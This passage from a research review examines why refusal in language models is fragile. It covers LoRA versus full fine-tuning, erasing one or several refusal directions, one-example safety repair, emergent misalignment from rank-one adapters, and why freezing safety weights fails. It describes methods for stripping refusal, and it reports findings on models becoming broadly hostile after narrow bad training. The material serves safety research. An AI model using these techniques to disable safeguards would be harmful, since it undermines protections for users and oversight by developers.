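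Full fine-tuning changed the same 14-billion-parameter model in many more directions, with a stable rank between about 40 and 100 in most layers. The rank-one adapters reached similar safety without these extra directions. Nothing in full fine-tuning discourages extra directions, so the rank of its update is a poor guide to the rank a behavior requires. Xue and Mirzasoleiman suspect that the extra directions cause the damage to reasoning.

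They support this with a simplified linear model. Suppose the change that a new task requires has stable rank k. An adapter of rank r, with r below k, then leaves an error on that task of at least

C × (1 − r/k)

where C is the error of a model that always outputs zero. If k is 50, a rank-one adapter leaves at least 98 percent of the error. If k is 1.2, it could leave as little as 17 percent.

A second bound concerns the ability that the adapter should leave alone. If the adapter has s more ranks than the new task needs, and the old ability has stable rank K, the damage to the old ability is at most about

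C × s/K

If the update has four more ranks than it needs, the bound is 26 percent of C for K = 15.5 and 3.4 percent for K = 118.5. In this model, then, a low-rank change does little harm to an ability spread over many directions. Xue and Mirzasoleiman call K and k intrinsic dimensions, but both are stable ranks, which differ from the quantity that Aghajanyan and colleagues measured. The derivation assumes that the old and new tasks depend on entirely separate directions in the input, so it can't show that safety and reasoning are separate in a language model.

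The second bound predicts that LoRA should lose its advantage when the ability to be preserved is simpler than reasoning. Xue and Mirzasoleiman report this for the instruction-tuned model Qwen2 1.5B, where LoRA no longer gave a good balance between safety and ordinary tasks. But this is a single model, much smaller than the others.

LoRA's advantage can survive in larger instruction-tuned models. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to refuse, using only safety data. Full fine-tuning and LoRA both cut the Llama model's compliance with one set of jailbreaks from 18.3 percent to below half a percent. Its MMLU score fell from 54.5 to 9.3 percent with full fine-tuning, but only to 53.5 percent with LoRA. Guessing would score about 25 percent, so forgotten facts alone can't explain the fully fine-tuned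 model's score, and Mou and colleagues found that such models often refused harmless questions. The failure in Qwen2 1.5B may therefore have more to do with its size or with the tests.

### Repairing a model with one example

Refusal is also easy to restore after harmful fine-tuning has removed it. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on harmful data and then on a single example, in which a user asks how to bypass security checks and gets a short refusal. The table shows harmful compliance at each stage.

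| Model | Original | After harmful fine-tuning | After repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

The repair also worked when the harmful examples were mixed with ordinary training data, and the models kept what they had learned from the ordinary data. GPT-4.1, a closed OpenAI model, complied with 12.4 percent of harmful requests after training on database queries and with none after repair. That repair used ten examples, the minimum OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepts.

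The choice of example matters, and Zhang and colleagues used an optimization method to pick theirs from 256 candidates. In Llama 2 7B, a refusal about one specific topic left harmful compliance between 0.6 and 16.4 percent, depending on the topic. Three less specific refusals brought it to 0.3 percent or less.

They attribute the result to the gradient that the example produces. In four models, the top 20 directions of the safety gradient accounted for 86 to 95 percent of its squared norm, and changing the weights along only those directions was enough to restore safety.

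However, a low-rank gradient is weak evidence that safety itself is low-rank. Each token contributes a rank-one matrix to the gradient of a weight matrix, so a 30-token example on any subject gives a gradient of rank 30 at most. Showing that safety gradients have unusually low rank would require comparing them with gradients from equally short examples on other subjects.

The gradient from one general refusal is much like the gradient from the whole set of 256. On a scale where 1 means complete overlap, their main directions overlapped by 0.75 to 0.94. This helps explain how one example can replace many, but it also fits the other explanations. If refusal depended on a single direction, or if harmful fine-tuning had mainly changed how answers begin, different refusals should also change the weights in similar ways.

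Low-rank repair seems to work whether or not the damage is low-rank. *LSSF* (2026) extracts low-rank safety components and reports that they preserve safety under both LoRA and full fine-tuning.

### Broad misbehavior from a rank-one adapter

Low-rank updates can also greatly change behaviors other than refusal. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or risky financial advice, gives harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced this effect with a rank-one adapter and reported a sharp transition during training.

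In July 2026, Rao, Gong and colleagues questioned in *An Emergent Mirage* how robust the phenomenon is. They trained Qwen2.5 14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again, once with a single rank-one adapter and once with rank-32 adapters throughout the model. The misbehavior appeared in both cases, which supports the claim that rank one is enough to produce it.

Their criticism concerns how the misalignment starts and how it is reversed. At first, about 40 examples of safe advice seemed to realign the model, and the rank-one version then resisted further bad examples. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared and bad examples could misalign the model again. Earlier work had also linked sudden turns in the adapter's direction during training to the onset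 of misbehavior, but these turns didn't consistently coincide with changes in behavior.

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, found that realignment is easy across a wider range of data. They trained LoRA adapters on bad answers in twelve combinations of topic and task, such as medical advice or summaries of sports texts. The resulting misbehavior spread more readily to requests for the same task than to requests on the same topic. Training on good answers from almost any combination largely removed it.

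Emergent misalignment is a different failure from the loss of refusal. It shows up mainly in answers to harmless questions, and Rao and colleagues saw no strong effect on StrongREJECT, which consists of harmful requests. A rank-one adapter can therefore make a model broadly worse while leaving most of its refusals in place. This supports the view that low rank is enough for many kinds of change, but it also shows that an update's effect depends on the training data as well as the rank.

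### Does LoRA harm refusal more than full fine-tuning?

In an early comparison, Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) found that LoRA preserved refusal less well than full fine-tuning, even though it restricts how the weights can change. Their paper, *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, studied two sizes of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. Its developers made it by fine-tuning Vicuna, an aligned text model, on image and text data. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful text-only requests from AdvBench. The original Vicuna models complied with 3.3 percent (7B) and 0.4 percent (13B) of these requests.

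| Model | Training data | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7B | Original | 6.5% | 10.6% |
| 7B | Harmful items removed | 5.8% | 6.0% |
| 13B | Original | 2.1% | 4.4% |
| 13B | Harmful items removed | 1.7% | 1.0% |

The original data included some harmful material, and Llama Guard labelled 247 items unsafe. After Zong, Bohdal and colleagues removed the harmful items they identified, the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning nearly closed. They conclude that LoRA learns more readily from a small number of harmful examples. But a gap remained on a second set of unsafe requests, where the 13B model trained on the cleaned data complied with 10.5 percent after LoRA and 6.5 percent after full fine-tuning.

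In Hossain and colleagues' 2026 comparison, by contrast, LoRA did slightly less damage than full fine-tuning. The LLaVA study measured a side effect of ordinary training with a little harmful material mixed in, so the result depended on how strongly the model learned from that material under each method. Hossain and colleagues instead set out to remove refusal and kept only the most harmful runs. Under those conditions, both methods come close to the maximum damage, which leaves little room for a difference.

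The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, can also create or hide a difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines found that LoRA works best at about ten times the learning rate of full fine-tuning, so using the same rate for both puts one at a disadvantage. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared the two methods on a related task, sorting prompts into safe and unsafe. The first comparison was inconclusive. After the experimenters chose a learning rate for each method, LoRA scored 84.5 percent and full fine-tuning 84.1 percent, a difference within the margin of one percentage point for equivalence.

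Results differ far more among studies that use only LoRA than between LoRA and full fine-tuning, so the choice of data, model and test evidently matters much more than the choice between the two methods. *Skin-Deep* (2026) raised harmful compliance to 100 percent in six of seven models with a small set of harmless examples. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also trained adapters on harmless data, but their two 8-billion-parameter models ended one set of runs about as safe as they had started.

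The kind of adapter also matters. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, trained four aligned models on harmful answers using several methods. LoRA and two close relatives greatly reduced safety in most of the models. IA3, which only rescales signals that the model already computes, had little effect. Rescaling each signal separately trains very few parameters but generally amounts to a full-rank change in the weights, so neither a high rank nor a small number of trained parameters predicts the damage. Gemma 2 resisted all four kinds of adapter when trained to imitate answers, but it did not resist a method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers.

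LoRA and full fine-tuning appear about equally effective when the training data are meant to remove refusal. LoRA may be somewhat riskier when ordinary data contain a few harmful examples, but the evidence for this comes mainly from one pair of older models. The LLaVA runs on cleaned data suggest little difference between the methods when the data contain nothing harmful, although the filter relied on Llama Guard and probably missed some harmful items.

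### Testing whether refusal is a special case

None of this establishes whether refusal is easier to change than other behavior. That would require a matched comparison of the rank needed to change each.

Mou and colleagues trained three adapters for Llama 3.1 8B, on safety, code and finance, using about 4,000 examples for each. The safety adapter did the least damage to general ability. The input directions it responded to also overlapped least with those the original weights respond to most strongly.

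Some of that separation comes from LoRA itself. The matrix A, which determines the directions an adapter responds to, starts out random, and in a space with thousands of dimensions, random directions are nearly orthogonal to any small set of fixed ones. That can't explain why the code and finance adapters overlapped more, so safety may be easier to separate from a model's other abilities. But the comparison measured interference between abilities, not the rank each change needs. Mou and colleagues varied the rank for safety and found that rank made only a slight difference.

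A matched comparison would train separate copies of one model to refuse more, to refuse less, and to adopt unrelated habits that are just as broad, such as always answering in French. Each task would use a similar amount of data and its own best learning rate. Researchers could then find the smallest rank that achieves, say, 90 percent of the effect of full fine-tuning on each task. If changing refusal took about the same rank as changing the other habits, its fragility would be an ordinary consequence of how easily large models change. If it took clearly less, the explanation would have to be something particular to refusal, such as its dependence on a single direction, a small set of weights, or a shallow change to how answers begin.

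Rank may be too coarse a measure for this test, because rank one could be enough for every habit on the list. Morris and colleagues' method would allow a finer comparison, since it can vary the number of trained parameters from one upward. If every habit needed the same size of update, the other explanations could still be right about how refusal works, because answering in French might also depend on a single direction or on the first few tokens. That result would only remove the reason to think that safety training is more fragile than other training.

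## Is refusal one direction or many?

The first dispute among the four explanations is over how many directions refusal depends on. Arditi and colleagues removed most refusals by erasing one direction in each of 13 models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. Several teams have since reported more than one direction. Some found other directions that each control refusal alone, and others found models in which erasing one direction isn't enough.

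These findings have nearly opposite consequences for how easily refusal can be removed. If a model refuses only when its activations have a large component along both of two directions, erasing either one stops it from refusing, so the second direction makes refusal easier to remove. If a large component along either direction is enough, an attacker has to erase both, which makes refusal harder to remove.

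### Cones of directions

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions by optimization instead of subtracting averages. A direction qualified if adding more of it steadily raised the chance of refusal, and if erasing it made the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones. In Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, erasing the optimized directions removed refusal about as well as erasing the usual ones and had fewer side effects. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, erasing the usual direction lowered Qwen2.5 14B's score from 70.8 to 63.3, while erasing the optimized one lowered it only to 67.9. Some of the damage that Arditi and colleagues saw on this test may therefore come from an imprecise direction.

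Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for whole regions of such directions, which they call concept cones. A cone contains every combination of a few basis directions in which no coefficient is negative:

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ ≥ 0 and at least one above 0

The basis directions b₁ to bₙ are at right angles to each other. If b₁ is (1, 0, 0) and b₂ is (0, 1, 0), the cone is a quarter of a plane. It contains (0.6, 0.8, 0) but not (0.6, −0.8, 0), since a negative amount of b₂ would work against refusal.

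They found cones with up to five dimensions in every model they tested. To check the interior of each cone, they sampled 256 directions from it and erased them one at a time. Erasing the weakest samples removed far fewer refusals as the number of dimensions grew, so the larger cones include some poor directions. Larger Qwen2.5 models supported larger cones, perhaps because their activations contain more numbers (5,120 in the 14-billion-parameter model and 1,536 in the 1.5-billion-parameter model).

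Each direction in a cone is meant to work alone, so breaking refusal takes only one edit even when the cone has five dimensions. The extra dimensions mean that many different edits can do it.

The basis directions may not correspond to separate mechanisms. Erasing one of two orthogonal directions leaves the component along the other unchanged at that layer, but can change it at later layers, which compute from what remains. Suppose one layer writes 4 along (1, 0, 0), and a later layer reads that number and writes the same amount along (0, 1, 0). The activation goes from (4, 0, 0) to (4, 4, 0). Erasing the first direction before the later layer reads it makes that layer write zero, so both components disappear.

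Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction orthogonal to the difference in means, but erasing either one weakened the other in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter criterion than orthogonality, called representational independence. Two directions are representationally independent if erasing either one doesn't change the cosine between the activations and the other direction at any layer.

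Several directions came close to meeting this criterion. Those found later in the search removed fewer refusals, but still clearly more than random directions did. In Gemma 2 2B, erasing several together removed more refusals than erasing one, and erasing four or more removed more than erasing the difference-in-means direction. This is good evidence that several partly separate signals contribute to refusal in that model.

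However, optimization can find a direction that disrupts refusal even if the model doesn't normally use it. Wollschläger and colleagues also trained every direction on the same target answers, which they had generated with the difference-in-means direction. They did find that text can affect one of the independent directions. Adversarial suffixes designed to suppress that direction did so, and they got past refusal 36 percent of the time.

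### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests for reasons other than harm. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals to help with crimes, produce hate speech, attempt tasks the model can't do, and answer questions that are incomplete or treat the model as a person. It computed a difference-in-means direction for each kind in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B.

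In Gemma, the refusal directions for crimes and hate speech had a cosine similarity of 0.92, compared with 0.40 for crimes and incomplete questions and 0.13 for general safety requests and incomplete questions. Directions from different samples of the same kind of request had an average cosine above 0.95, so sampling noise can't explain these differences.

The directions seem to reflect the reason for refusing more than the topic. In one test, the experimenters kept the topics of the safety requests but rewrote them to ask for things the model can't do. They then rebuilt the direction from the new requests and added it to Gemma's activations. The number of responses to harmful requests that cited the model's limitations rose from 6 to 26 out of 50. Two of the six rewritings had no such effect.

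Although the directions differ, adding any of them at the strength used in the main comparison had much the same effect on how often the models refused. With every direction, Gemma refused at least 92 percent of harmful requests and 93 percent of harmless ones. When a model refuses nearly everything, though, its refusal rates can't vary much between directions. At a lower strength, adding the direction for incomplete questions made Gemma refuse 38 percent of harmless requests, while adding the one for crimes made it refuse 66 percent. Gemma refused more than 90 percent of harmful requests in both cases. The paper's appendix acknowledges that the directions' effects differ at moderate strength.

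The choice of direction affected the wording of refusals more clearly, at least in Gemma. With the direction for questions that treat the model as a person, all of Gemma's sampled refusals cited its limitations. Refusals from Llama and Qwen still cited safety most often.

Erasing a direction shows the differences between kinds of refusal more clearly than adding one does. The experimenters erased a single safety direction from Gemma and tested it on requests it had previously refused. It then refused none of the requests about crimes or hate speech, but still refused 34 to 45 percent of those that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond its abilities. One direction can therefore control most refusals of harmful requests without controlling every kind of refusal.

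The paper used sparse autoencoders to see what the directions have in common. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a learned list, which had 16,384 entries for Gemma. For each kind of refusal, the paper ranked features by how much more often they were active on refused requests than on harmless requests that the model answered. Any two kinds shared at least 731 of their top 1,000 features. Other features were specific to one or a few kinds, such as features for requests to transcribe audio. Adding a direction built from ten top features also raised refusals, while random features had a much weaker effect.

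According to the paper, refusals share a core of features, and other features affect the wording. The overlap probably makes that core look larger than it is, because most of the comparisons used the same pool of harmless requests.

*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) finds that a model's activations vary along more directions on harmless requests it wrongly refuses than on harmful requests.

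### Refusing for lack of knowledge

The 11 kinds of request also differ in topic and form, which makes the directions harder to compare. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* with 213 matched sets of four requests. One request in a set might ask for the phone number of someone who doesn't exist, which the model can't know. Another might ask for a real person's private number, which the model should decline to give for safety reasons. The other two are close variants of these that it should answer.

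Son and colleagues compared a knowledge direction and a safety direction, each computed as the difference in mean activations between refused requests and their answerable variants. They did this in three chat models and in versions they trained further on both kinds of refusal. At the layer where the two directions were most similar, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79.

Son and colleagues also report that each direction has a component of 0.92 to 0.95 along a common direction midway between them. This is not separate evidence, because it follows from the cosine. Two unit vectors with cosine c each have a component along the midway direction of

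√((1 + c)/2)

which is 0.92 when c is 0.70.

The overlap is asymmetric. A probe trained on safety refusals was 80 to 86 percent accurate on knowledge refusals, but one trained on knowledge refusals was only 58 to 63 percent accurate on safety refusals, where chance is 50 percent. The two directions differed most clearly in the last layers, where the safety direction favored words such as "illegal" and "privacy" and the knowledge direction favored words about availability and uncertainty. Son and colleagues infer that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies the reason.

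Their cosine for Gemma 2 9B is 0.71. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* found much lower cosines, from 0.13 to 0.31, between general safety requests and the four kinds that concern ability or missing information. Some of the difference comes from reporting the best layer. The matching may also raise the cosine, because a request for a nonexistent person's phone number still looks like a privacy violation, and the model may decline it partly for safety reasons. This could also explain why the safety probe works so well on knowledge refusals.

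### Where one direction was not enough

*Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (Winninger, 2026) provides the main evidence that several directions must be removed from some models to stop them refusing. Winninger edited the weights of four Qwen3 reasoning models and the older Qwen2.5 7B, using the difference in means and a new method that can find several directions. Two language models judged whether the answers were harmful, and the table shows the resulting harmful compliance.

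| Model | Unedited | One direction, difference in means | One direction, new method | Three directions, new method | Five directions, new method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1% | 65% | 77% | 75% | 96% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 20% | 80% | 73% | 72% | 94% |
| Qwen3 4B | 2% | 51% | 52% | 83% | 92% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 7% | 20% | 62% | 73% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0% | 6% | 6% | 17% | 19% |

One direction was enough to remove about half or more of the refusals in the two smaller Qwen3 models, but not in the two larger ones. Winninger suggests that larger models encode complex behaviors in more dimensions.

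The 14-billion-parameter model is weak evidence for this, because even removing five directions left most of its refusals in place. Refusal in that model might depend on many more directions, or the method might have missed the important ones. The edited model also lost accuracy on a general-knowledge exam. Winninger could not explain the loss and suggests it may be a limitation of the method.

Erasing up to ten random directions had no effect on refusal in the two larger models, so general damage doesn't explain the results for Qwen3 8B. In the smallest model, random erasures raised compliance from 22 to 45 percent, so general damage probably explains part of the single-direction effect there. The refusal directions after the first also did poorly when Winninger added them to Qwen3 8B's activations. The first made the model refuse harmless requests, but the second soon made it produce nonsense,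 and the other three had little or no effect.

### Why the results differ

Size alone can't explain why erasing one direction worked in 2024 but failed in the larger Qwen3 models, since the 2024 experiments included a model with 72 billion parameters. Erasing the difference-in-means direction also gave 65 percent compliance in Qwen2.5 7B but 7 percent in Qwen3 8B, although the two models are nearly the same size.

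Another result for the same model is even harder to reconcile with an effect of size. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) reports 91 percent harmful compliance after erasing one direction from Qwen3 14B, where Winninger found 6 percent. The two studies used different test requests, and Winninger compressed the models to run them on a laptop. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* also selected the direction whose removal reduced refusals most, while Winninger's new method selected layers by how well a classifier could separate harmful from harmless requests. Information that helps a classifier does not necessarily control refusal, as Wei and colleagues found with attention heads.

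The choice of example requests can strongly affect how many refusals a direction removes. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, two directions derived from different selections of requests in the same collection removed 2 and 76 percent of Gemma's refusals. A failed attempt with one direction is therefore weak evidence that no single direction would work.

Model generation doesn't consistently explain the pattern either. In Young's comparison of older and newer releases, the newer Gemma model kept more refusals than the older one after direction-based removal, but only because of one set of test requests, about malicious code. On public test sets, the newer model kept fewer.

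Reasoning training could matter because a reasoning model reads its own written reasoning before it answers. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) studied this in a reasoning model based on Llama 3.1 8B, using 100 harmful requests that it normally refused. They pushed its activations away from refusal along a single direction and varied what happened to the reasoning.

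| Reasoning | Activations pushed away from refusal? | Harmful compliance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original reasoning kept | Yes | 39% |
| No reasoning | Yes | 70% |
| New reasoning written during the push | Yes | 94% |
| The same new reasoning reused | No | 48% |

The original reasoning evidently helped the model refuse, much as the default system prompt did in the edited Llama 2. But a model with permanently altered weights generates its reasoning with those weights, so the 94 percent figure is the closest to ordinary use. One direction was therefore still enough to remove most refusals in this model.

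*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) found that erasing one direction raised harmful compliance in all four reasoning models tested, including Qwen3 8B and GPT-OSS-20B. Erasure worked less reliably than in ordinary chat models and typically lowered scores on reasoning tests by 5 to 30 percent. Three of the models had learned to reason by imitating a larger model, while OpenAI had trained GPT-OSS-20B to reason explicitly about safety policies. On requests that a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered, the first few sentences of an imitating model's reasoning often determined whether it refused, while the outcome was determined more gradually in GPT-OSS-20B.

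How models learned to refuse may therefore explain more than whether they reason. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) links repetitive refusal openings in the training data to a signal concentrated in few directions, though only in one small model.

How refusals are counted also matters more for reasoning models. In 50 answers that Yang and colleagues labelled by hand, a search for stock phrases caught 36 percent of the refusals, while a safety classifier caught 84 percent. Phrase counts can therefore make one-direction edits look more effective than they are. Winninger's two judges disagreed on 16 percent of answers, far too few to explain the difference between 6 and 91 percent.

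Together, these results suggest that refusal of harmful requests often has one dominant direction and several weaker contributors. They don't establish that the number of directions grows with model size.

### What the number of directions changes

Even several directions would fit in a small update. Erasing k orthogonal directions extends the rank-one edit by one term for each direction:

W′ = W − r₁(r₁ᵀW) − r₂(r₂ᵀW) − … − rₖ(rₖᵀW)

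The whole change therefore has rank at most k. Five directions make up about 0.12 percent of a 4,096-dimensional space. Erasing five directions changes a matrix by about 3.5 percent of its norm, by the same estimate that gave 1.6 percent for erasing one.

The number could be somewhat larger than five without changing this conclusion. Reblitz-Richardson estimated the number of directions along which activations vary at the token where each of four models commits to an answer. The estimate is the square of the summed variances divided by the sum of their squares, so variances of 4, 1 and 1 give 36/18, or 2 effective dimensions. The models had 8.6 to 14.7 effective dimensions at that token. In the three models for which the paper gives a comparison, tokens within the text had more than 33. Erasing 15 directions would still be a change of rank 15 at most.

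This estimate isn't a strict upper limit, because directions with little variance barely count toward it. In OLMo 3, the refusal direction was among those with the least variance.

If refusal involves many directions, that weakens the strongest form of the single-direction view, but the low-rank argument for why small updates are enough still holds. The number of directions matters more for defenses, because a monitor or safeguard built around one direction could miss an update that acts along another.

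An adapter can also weaken refusal without erasing these directions. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, LoRA made Qwen3-32B highly harmful, even though Winninger erased five directions from a smaller model in the same family without removing most of its refusals.

To show that refusal is too widely spread for small updates to remove, researchers would need a model that keeps refusing after harmful fine-tuning with adapters of every rank up to, say, 64, but stops after full fine-tuning on the same data. They would have to tune the learning rate separately for each method and apply the adapters to the same matrices that full fine-tuning changes. Hossain and colleagues' results suggest otherwise, since LoRA did nearly as much damage as full fine-tuning.

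## Why refusal weakens even when the safety weights are left alone

If refusal depended on a particular set of weights, freezing them during fine-tuning should protect it. Wei and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B Chat. They used the pruning score to rank the weights by their importance to refusals, froze the top-ranked ones, and fine-tuned the rest on ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The table shows harmful compliance on 100 AdvBench requests after training.

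| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 9.6% | 52% | 92% | 94% |
| 19.2% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 28.8% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48.1% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67.3% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing clearly helped only with ten training examples. With 100, freezing two thirds of the model prevented just five of the 94 harmful answers. These counts come from matching phrases, so they may overstate useful compliance in every row.

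The larger frozen sets should contain nearly all of the roughly 3 percent of weights whose removal destroyed refusal. But freezing 67 percent of the model still leaves about two billion weights trainable, roughly a hundred times as many as in a rank-8 adapter.

A frozen weight's contribution can also change when earlier layers change its input. For example, a frozen row (1, 2) outputs 5 for the input (3, 1), but only 2 if earlier layers change that input to (1, 0.5). Chhabra and colleagues saw this happen in the medical Llama 2 model.

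Training an adapter only on the attention matrices is in effect a stricter freezing test, because it leaves every MLP weight unchanged. In Llama 3.1 8B, the MLPs hold about four fifths of the layers' weights. Cao and colleagues trained 120 versions of their models this way on benign data, and refusal weakened in at least 66 of them.

Researchers have proposed three explanations for why protecting the safety weights fails: other weights can serve the same function, no weights are specific to safety, or the shape of the loss steers training toward the sensitive weights.

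### Other weights can do the same job

Wei and colleagues hypothesized that fine-tuning creates new routes that bypass the old refusal mechanism. They took the idea from *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which studied how preference tuning made GPT-2 less toxic. The MLP vectors that promote toxic text were still there after training, and every part of the model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the original. Many tiny changes together had let the model bypass those vectors. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) later studied four models, including Llama 3.1 8B, and found that a few toxic neurons only partly explain the reduction in toxicity.

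*Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks* (Poppi, Yong and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence about refusal. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on harmful examples and scored each weight by multiplying its change during training by its gradient. They copied the highest-scoring weights, at most a fifth of the model, into the original aligned model to see how harmful those weights alone made it. Then they repeated the training with those weights frozen, found the new highest-scoring weights, and copied those into the original model instead.

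The table shows how often Qwen2 gave harmful answers in five languages after training on English examples. An answer counts as harmful only if two automated judges agree.

| Model | English | Italian | Chinese | Bengali | Arabic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.0% | 6.1% | 0.0% | 9.0% | 3.4% |
| Fine-tuned, nothing frozen | 50.8% | 50.2% | 48.6% | 40.0% | 42.5% |
| Original with the first set copied in | 31.7% | 22.5% | 20.0% | 29.8% | 23.8% |
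| Original with the second set copied in | 30.5% | 23.2% | 16.2% | 30.8% | 17.5% |

The second set did about as much damage as the first in three languages and somewhat less in Chinese and Arabic. Poppi and colleagues also stress that the two sets have no weights in common, but their method guarantees this, because a frozen weight doesn't change, so its score is zero and it can't be selected again. The evidence comes from the copying experiment, which shows that other weights can undo refusal when the training data is harmful. It doesn't explain why benign data would have the same effect.

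Fine-tuning may weaken refusal through the existing route rather than "new routes", by changing the unfrozen weights more. Suppose 100 weights each contribute 1 to a refusal signal, and the model refuses if the total is at least 50. When all the weights can change, lowering each contribution to just under 0.5 stops the refusal. When 67 are frozen, the other 33 have to fall to about −0.52 each, which is three times as large a change per weight. Freezing would then delay the loss of refusal without preventing it. This fits the results of Wei and colleagues, who found that freezing helped at ten examples but had almost no benefit by 50 examples.

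In *Safety Anchor*, Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) argue that weight changes that produce harmful behavior exist throughout the space of weights. They trained eight rank-one updates to Llama 3.1 8B on harmful data, each restricted to reading a different random direction in its input. With each update, a classifier judged more than 65 percent of the model's answers harmful. The cosine similarity between any two updates was below 0.01, which Lu and colleagues take as a sign that there are many independent ways to produce harmful behavior.

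That near-zero similarity also follows from the design. If one update is the column b₁ times the row a₁ and another is b₂ times a₂, then

cosine between the updates = (cosine between a₁ and a₂) × (cosine between b₁ and b₂)

The rows are nearly orthogonal because they are random, so the product is close to zero even if b₁ and b₂ are identical. All eight updates could therefore write the same thing into the model, such as a push against refusal. The experiment does show that an update can undo refusal whichever input direction it reads, so a defense that blocks a few directions in the weights is unlikely to work.

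The distance the weights move is also a poor guide to how much refusal weakens. When Lu and colleagues penalized movement away from the aligned weights during harmful training, the share of harmful answers rose from 8 to 73 percent between steps 60 and 600, while the distance fell slightly, from 0.90 to 0.88. Ordinary training on a harmless task moved the weights farther, by more than 2. Penalizing changes in the activations failed in much the same way.

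Lu and colleagues also tried holding the activations for a few harmful requests fixed at a single layer. This failed at every intermediate layer they tested. The share of harmful answers was 77 percent with layer 2 held and still 56 percent with layer 30 of 32 held. So the last two layers, with whatever their attention brought in from other tokens, were enough to restore many of the harmful answers. Holding the final layer reduced the share to 5.8 percent, which is less surprising because the final activation directly determines the model's next word.

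### Whether safety has any weights of its own

Freezing would also fail if safety and general ability used the same weights, because there would be no separate set to protect. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe and colleagues searched five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters for separate safety directions in the weights, rather than for individual safety weights.

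The researchers built two candidates for a safety subspace. The first came from the difference in weights between each aligned model and its base model. The second came from the change in weights after training the base model only on safe answers. For each candidate, they kept the directions along which the weights had changed most. They then fine-tuned the models on math problems and, separately, on harmful examples, and measured how much of each update lay in the candidate subspaces.

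The candidate subspaces contained equal shares of the math update and the harmful update, and no more of either than a random subspace of the same size. But keeping only the part of the math update that lay in these subspaces improved math scores more than keeping an equally large random part, and keeping only the corresponding part of the harmful update made the model more harmful. Any training along these directions seems to have a large effect.

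Next, they trained the models on a mix of 20% harmful examples and 80% math, then removed the part of the update inside the candidate subspace. Harmfulness and math ability dropped together, and math ability fell faster than it did when they removed random directions. If the subspace were specific to safety, removing that part of the update should have reduced harmfulness more than math ability.

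Their scores for the same mixture vary more than this summary implies. The table shows results for three Qwen2.5 models when keeping only the part of the update that lies in the top quarter of the alignment directions. Harmfulness is scored from 1 to 5.

| Model | Math score: before → top quarter → full update | Harmfulness: before → top quarter → full update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5B | 0.47 → 0.53 → 0.60 | 1.55 → 1.65 → 2.16 |
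| 3B | 0.61 → 0.64 → 0.73 | 1.47 → 1.58 → 1.99 |
| 7B | 0.74 → 0.75 → 0.81 | 1.30 → 1.56 → 1.96 |

In the largest model, the top quarter produced about 39 percent of the rise in harmfulness and 14 percent of the gain in math. In the smallest, those shares were about 16 and 46 percent. No consistent safety subspace appears, but the tradeoff between safety and utility varies between models. The changes in harmfulness are small for a five-point scale, so some of this variation may be noise.

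Ponkshe and colleagues then compared the main directions of the updates. Harmful fine-tuning and safety training affect refusal in opposite ways, so if there were a shared safety subspace, their directions should overlap more than those of unrelated updates. In the aligned models, however, the math and harmful updates overlapped most. In the models trained only on safe answers, the math update overlapped with the safety update far more than the harmful update did.

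Poppi and colleagues' scores also suggest that models handle harmful examples and ordinary instructions partly with the same weights. The researchers selected the highest-scoring 20 percent of weights for each. The two sets shared about 36 percent of their weights in Qwen2 and about half in Llama 3.1, compared with the 20 percent expected by chance.

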